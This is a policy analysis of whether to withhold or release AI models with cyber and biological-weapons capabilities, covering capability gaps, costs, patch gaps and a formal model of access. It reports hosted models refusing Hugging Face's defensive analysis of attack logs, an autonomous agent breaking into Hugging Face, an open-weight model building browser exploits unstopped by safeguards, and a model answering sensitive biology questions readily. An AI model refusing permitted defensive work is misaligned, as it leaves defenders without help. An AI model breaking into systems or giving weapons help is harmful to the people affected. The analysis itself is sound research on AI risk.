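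According to Raschka, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on a general index when its weights came out in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models reached it on 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, against six or seven for the best models. The lead on long attacks ended when its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newer simulations less than five months after Mythos 5 came out, although neither could complete the hardest simulation.

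These comparisons measure what each model can do, which may differ from what the public can get it to do. For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Someone without approved access may already get more help with an exploit from an open-weight model than from a stronger closed model that blocks the request. Developers also have stronger private models, so the frontier may be further ahead than any public comparison shows.

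Withholding a model's weights makes a difference even if it delays attackers by only a few months. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had them that month. Fasano and colleagues count five months between its announcement and their analysis of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model they consider similar. Developers can easily repair a web browser in five months, but that is very little time to replace the computers in a power station.

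### How falling costs wear down a control

A capability also spreads as it gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 in computing per version. If the price of such work fell as fast as the price of reaching a given benchmark score, an attack would cost less than a dinner for two by the end of 2027. It might fall more slowly, since it is easier to cut the cost of answering benchmark questions than of completing long, messy tasks. The researchers also spent over $100,000 in total on their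 Firefox work, including experiments and a realistic test environment, and an attacker would have to repeat some of that work.

This is the cost of running a model that already exists. Lower running costs weaken any control that relies on money or scarce hardware. A spending cap that allowed 20 attempts this year would allow 260 next year. Lower costs also weaken the practical barrier around very large open-weight models such as Kimi K3, for which Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, according to Commey. That barrier is temporary if smaller models catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

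Price differences between models can matter as much as the general trend. At advertised prices, AISI's short cyber tasks cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, counting only the tasks that both models solved every time. An attacker on a small budget could run the cheaper model about 45 times for the price of one run with the other.

The cost of *training* determines how many organisations can build a model with the capability. When it falls, more developers can reach the same level independently, which Pilz and colleagues called the access effect. Export controls on chips act mainly on this cost, and do much less about a model that somebody has already published. An account check keeps a banned user out however cheap the model becomes, but it does little to limit access to the capability once several other developers can train an equivalent.

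Controls can therefore delay the spread of a capability, but as costs fall, they must become stricter each year to achieve the same delay. Toner concluded in 2025 that trying to keep a fixed capability scarce would require increasingly intrusive measures, because smaller and smaller companies, and eventually individuals, would be able to reach it.

### What defenders do with the time

Toner instead treats the delay as time to prepare. A capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes common later. Toner calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer*. Governments and companies can watch frontier models to learn which capabilities are coming, then strengthen whatever those capabilities threaten before the capabilities become cheap and widespread. On this view, a six-month delay that people use well reduces harm more than a two-year delay in which nobody prepares.

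Project Glasswing is the best evidence that defenders use the time that a limited release gives them. Its members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and they had access to Mythos Preview months before an open-weight model could do similar work. Z.ai later tried something similar on a smaller scale. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its controls, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Defenders can find many flaws in two weeks, but few organisations can test and install repairs that quickly.

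Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Software projects often publish a fix before it reaches users, and a capable model can work out from it what was wrong. The delay between publishing a fix and users receiving it is called the *patch gap*. Ament and colleagues tested all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, giving GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version came out. It built a working attack on every version, in as little as 12 hours, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. On the most recent versions, it also had to use a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed after the researchers reported it. So although Glasswing gives defenders a head start, the fixes they publish can show attackers what to target if those fixes are slow to reach users.

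Ament and colleagues recommend that defenders keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and move them from test versions to users faster. Firefox and Google's Chrome now update every week. Similar attacks on Chrome failed even after about $100,000 of computing, though they might have succeeded with a better model or better instructions.

The fourth premise, unlike the third, is therefore partly within defenders' control. A developer has little influence over how soon a rival publishes its weights, but it can choose which defenders get early access, pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them, and check whether the fixes have reached users before it widens a release.

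### What restriction costs

Restrictions can fail defenders when they need help. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. OpenAI later connected the break-in to its own internal security tests. As Commey recounts, Hugging Face's staff asked leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records private. Hugging Face recommended having a vetted model of one's own ready for work that hosted models reject, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

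One incident isn't enough to tell how often such refusals happen, but it fits a wider complaint that small defenders lose the most from selective access. Z.ai made the same complaint when promoting GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few companies with closed models controlling them.

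Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), make the broadest case against relying on restriction. They call policies that limit who can have powerful AI *nonproliferation*, and argue that these policies are hard to enforce and brittle, since one leak can defeat them. They also argue that restriction concentrates AI in a few companies, so many products share the same weaknesses and a single failure can affect them all. They prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm no matter who has the models. Better email filters, for example, work against AI-written scams whichever model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation would look more attractive if AI were about to become a superintelligence, but they expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did.

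Saxe reaches a similar conclusion from security practice, and goes further on access. Saxe argues that developers should offer cyber capabilities widely in closed models, while monitoring use and responding rapidly to abuse. Defenders, in turn, should fix the ordinary weaknesses behind most break-ins, such as old software, missing multi-factor authentication and accounts with too many permissions. Saxe also wants American developers to publish stronger open-weight models, and admits that this would give attackers more capability they could use unobserved. Saxe sees a greater danger in companies in democracies coming to run their servers with models that Beijing indirectly controls.

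Saxe's own account of attackers makes that trade look harder to accept. Saxe worries in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals running open-weight agents privately could manage teams of them through each stage of a break-in, with nobody watching. The two positions are consistent if attackers already have such a model, because withholding another would then mostly hurt defenders. They are harder to reconcile if a new open-weight model is clearly better than anything attackers have.

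Resilience works well against harms that come as many small incidents, because defenders can learn from the early ones, but it works badly where the first incident could be catastrophic or the defence takes years to build.

### Controls that start at a threshold

*Capability-triggered controls* are meant to limit the downsides of restriction by applying it only to models that need it. A developer or regulator sets a threshold in advance, such as the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy, tests each new model against it, and requires stronger safeguards and security only for models that cross it. Anthropic's safety policy works this way. Commey notes that OpenAI proposed a similar structure to the US Senate in 2023, with licensing or registration for the most capable models, and warned that it would need international coordination to last.

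A threshold answers much of the complaint about research and competition, because most models would stay below it and a hospital or start-up could go on using open weights as before. It also gives resilience time to develop in the few areas where a capability could arrive before the defence against it. A threshold is compatible in practice with Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, since email filters still work when a developer delays the release of one dangerous model.

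A threshold based only on the model can still lead to the wrong decision. Commey points out that two equally capable models may call for different release decisions if attackers can already get a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can deploy protection much faster in one case. A sensible trigger would therefore also include conditions for ending controls. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, continuing to withhold a closed one may protect very few people.

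The United States does not apply even the basic rule consistently. MacCarthy writes that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. A review based on capability would cover them.

### A model of who gets delayed

Commey turned the dispute into a mathematical model, in which a laboratory already has a model that is useful for both attack and defence. It can keep access controlled, give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with almost none. The main variables are:

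- λ_S and λ_D, the yearly rates at which sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders find an adequate substitute while the laboratory withholds the model. A rate of 2 means an average wait of half a year.
- q_S and q_D, how much the capability helps each group.
- m, the continuing harm from opportunistic misuse, and b, the continuing benefit of access, both of which depend on the release policy.
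- I, a one-off cost for harm that nobody can undo, such as that from weights that nobody can recall.
- μ, the yearly rate at which selected defenders get protection working, and τ, the length of their head start.
- ρ, a discount rate, which makes harm and benefit count for less the later they come.

Let A be the total time a group can expect to spend with a substitute, with later time discounted. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, meaning that the chance of success is the same in every week of trying, then

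$$A_S - A_D = \frac{\lambda_S-\lambda_D}{(\lambda_S+\rho)(\lambda_D+\rho)}$$

This difference is positive exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Withholding a model therefore gives sophisticated adversaries better access than ordinary defenders if the adversaries find substitutes faster.

In Commey's baseline, λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With a discount rate of 0.35, the adversaries' advantage is about 0.18 discounted years, or two months. The chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release would raise the group's chance of having the capability by then by the same amount. The next table gives the results after one year, assuming opportunists have no other route to the capability.

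| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the laboratory withholds | Percentage points that immediate release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 |
| Opportunists | 0% | 100 |

Release helps ordinary defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, as Saxe would expect, but it helps opportunists most. The better policy therefore depends on how much harm opportunists do, how much defenders achieve with the model, and how much it matters that nobody can take the weights back. Commey explicitly says that finding λ_S above λ_D is not by itself an argument for release.

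At the baseline values, a head start for defenders ranks best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access ranks third, and release with almost no safeguards ranks last. Commey chose these values for illustration rather than estimating them from data, and the ranking is sensitive to them. When Commey varied 13 inputs, controlled access ranked best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ranges.

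Commey makes several assumptions that matter a great deal. One is that a group either has an adequate substitute or doesn't, although real substitutes may be good at finding flaws and bad at using them. Commey also assumes that the laboratory keeps to its announced policy and that sophisticated adversaries can always remove safeguards from published weights. The most important assumption is that each group finds its substitute independently. That did not hold when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, because attackers and defenders could download it on the same day, so neither had an advantage in access. After such a release, the outcome depends on who puts the model to use faster, which Commey covers only in an extension.

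### Finding software flaws and helping with biological weapons

Commey also gives the chance that a selected defender finishes its protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the head start ends:

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

The formula is useful for comparing capabilities whose defences take very different times to build. The table assumes that the head start lasts six months and that adversaries need six months on average to find a substitute, roughly in line with the measured gaps. The defence times are invented.

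| Defence | Average time to put it in place | Chance that it is ready first |
|---|---|---|
| An update to a widely used browser | One month | 86% |
| Repairs to a hospital's old computer systems | One year | 26% |
| A new vaccine, from design to wide use | Five years | 6% |

For *finding software flaws*, the argument supports a short delay that gives defenders access first. More attackers with the capability means more attacks, but defenders use the same capability to repair software, so each month of restriction also delays repairs. Sophisticated attackers will get round the controls, but opportunists mostly won't have the capability until a comparable open-weight model appears. The delay of about five months has been long enough to repair well-maintained software but too short for organisations that update slowly, which need staff and money more than a longer restriction. Once an open-weight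 model can do the same work, continuing to restrict that level of capability mainly burdens defenders.

*Help with biological weapons* differs from software at almost every step of the argument. Very few people need detailed help making a pathogen more dangerous for defensive purposes, and developers can vet those few. Restriction therefore hinders much less legitimate work, and wide access does much less to strengthen the defence. A single successful attack could also kill a great many people, so there may be no series of small incidents to learn from. The first and fifth premises are both stronger here than for software.

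The third and fourth are weaker. On the same assumptions, if a vaccine takes five years, defenders would have only a 9% chance of being ready before adversaries found a substitute, even with a head start that never ended. Some defences are faster. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. Extending that screening to every supplier might take a year, which would give it the same 26% chance as the hospital of being ready in time. Toner's approach would fund such measures now, without waiting for a model to cross a threshold.

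A delay can be worthwhile in biology even if nobody uses it to prepare. If wide availability of a capability added a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, a five-month delay would avoid about 0.8 percentage points of that risk. The delay reduces the risk only while it lasts, so a developer who takes the risk seriously has reason to seek controls that last for years. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is one of the few controls that could last that long, at least for a model whose weights will be public.

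The five-month figure may not apply to biology, because most recent measurements cover general ability or cybersecurity. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The evidence on safeguards is clearer and less reassuring. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. Controls on laboratory materials and equipment can still protect people if controls on the model fail.
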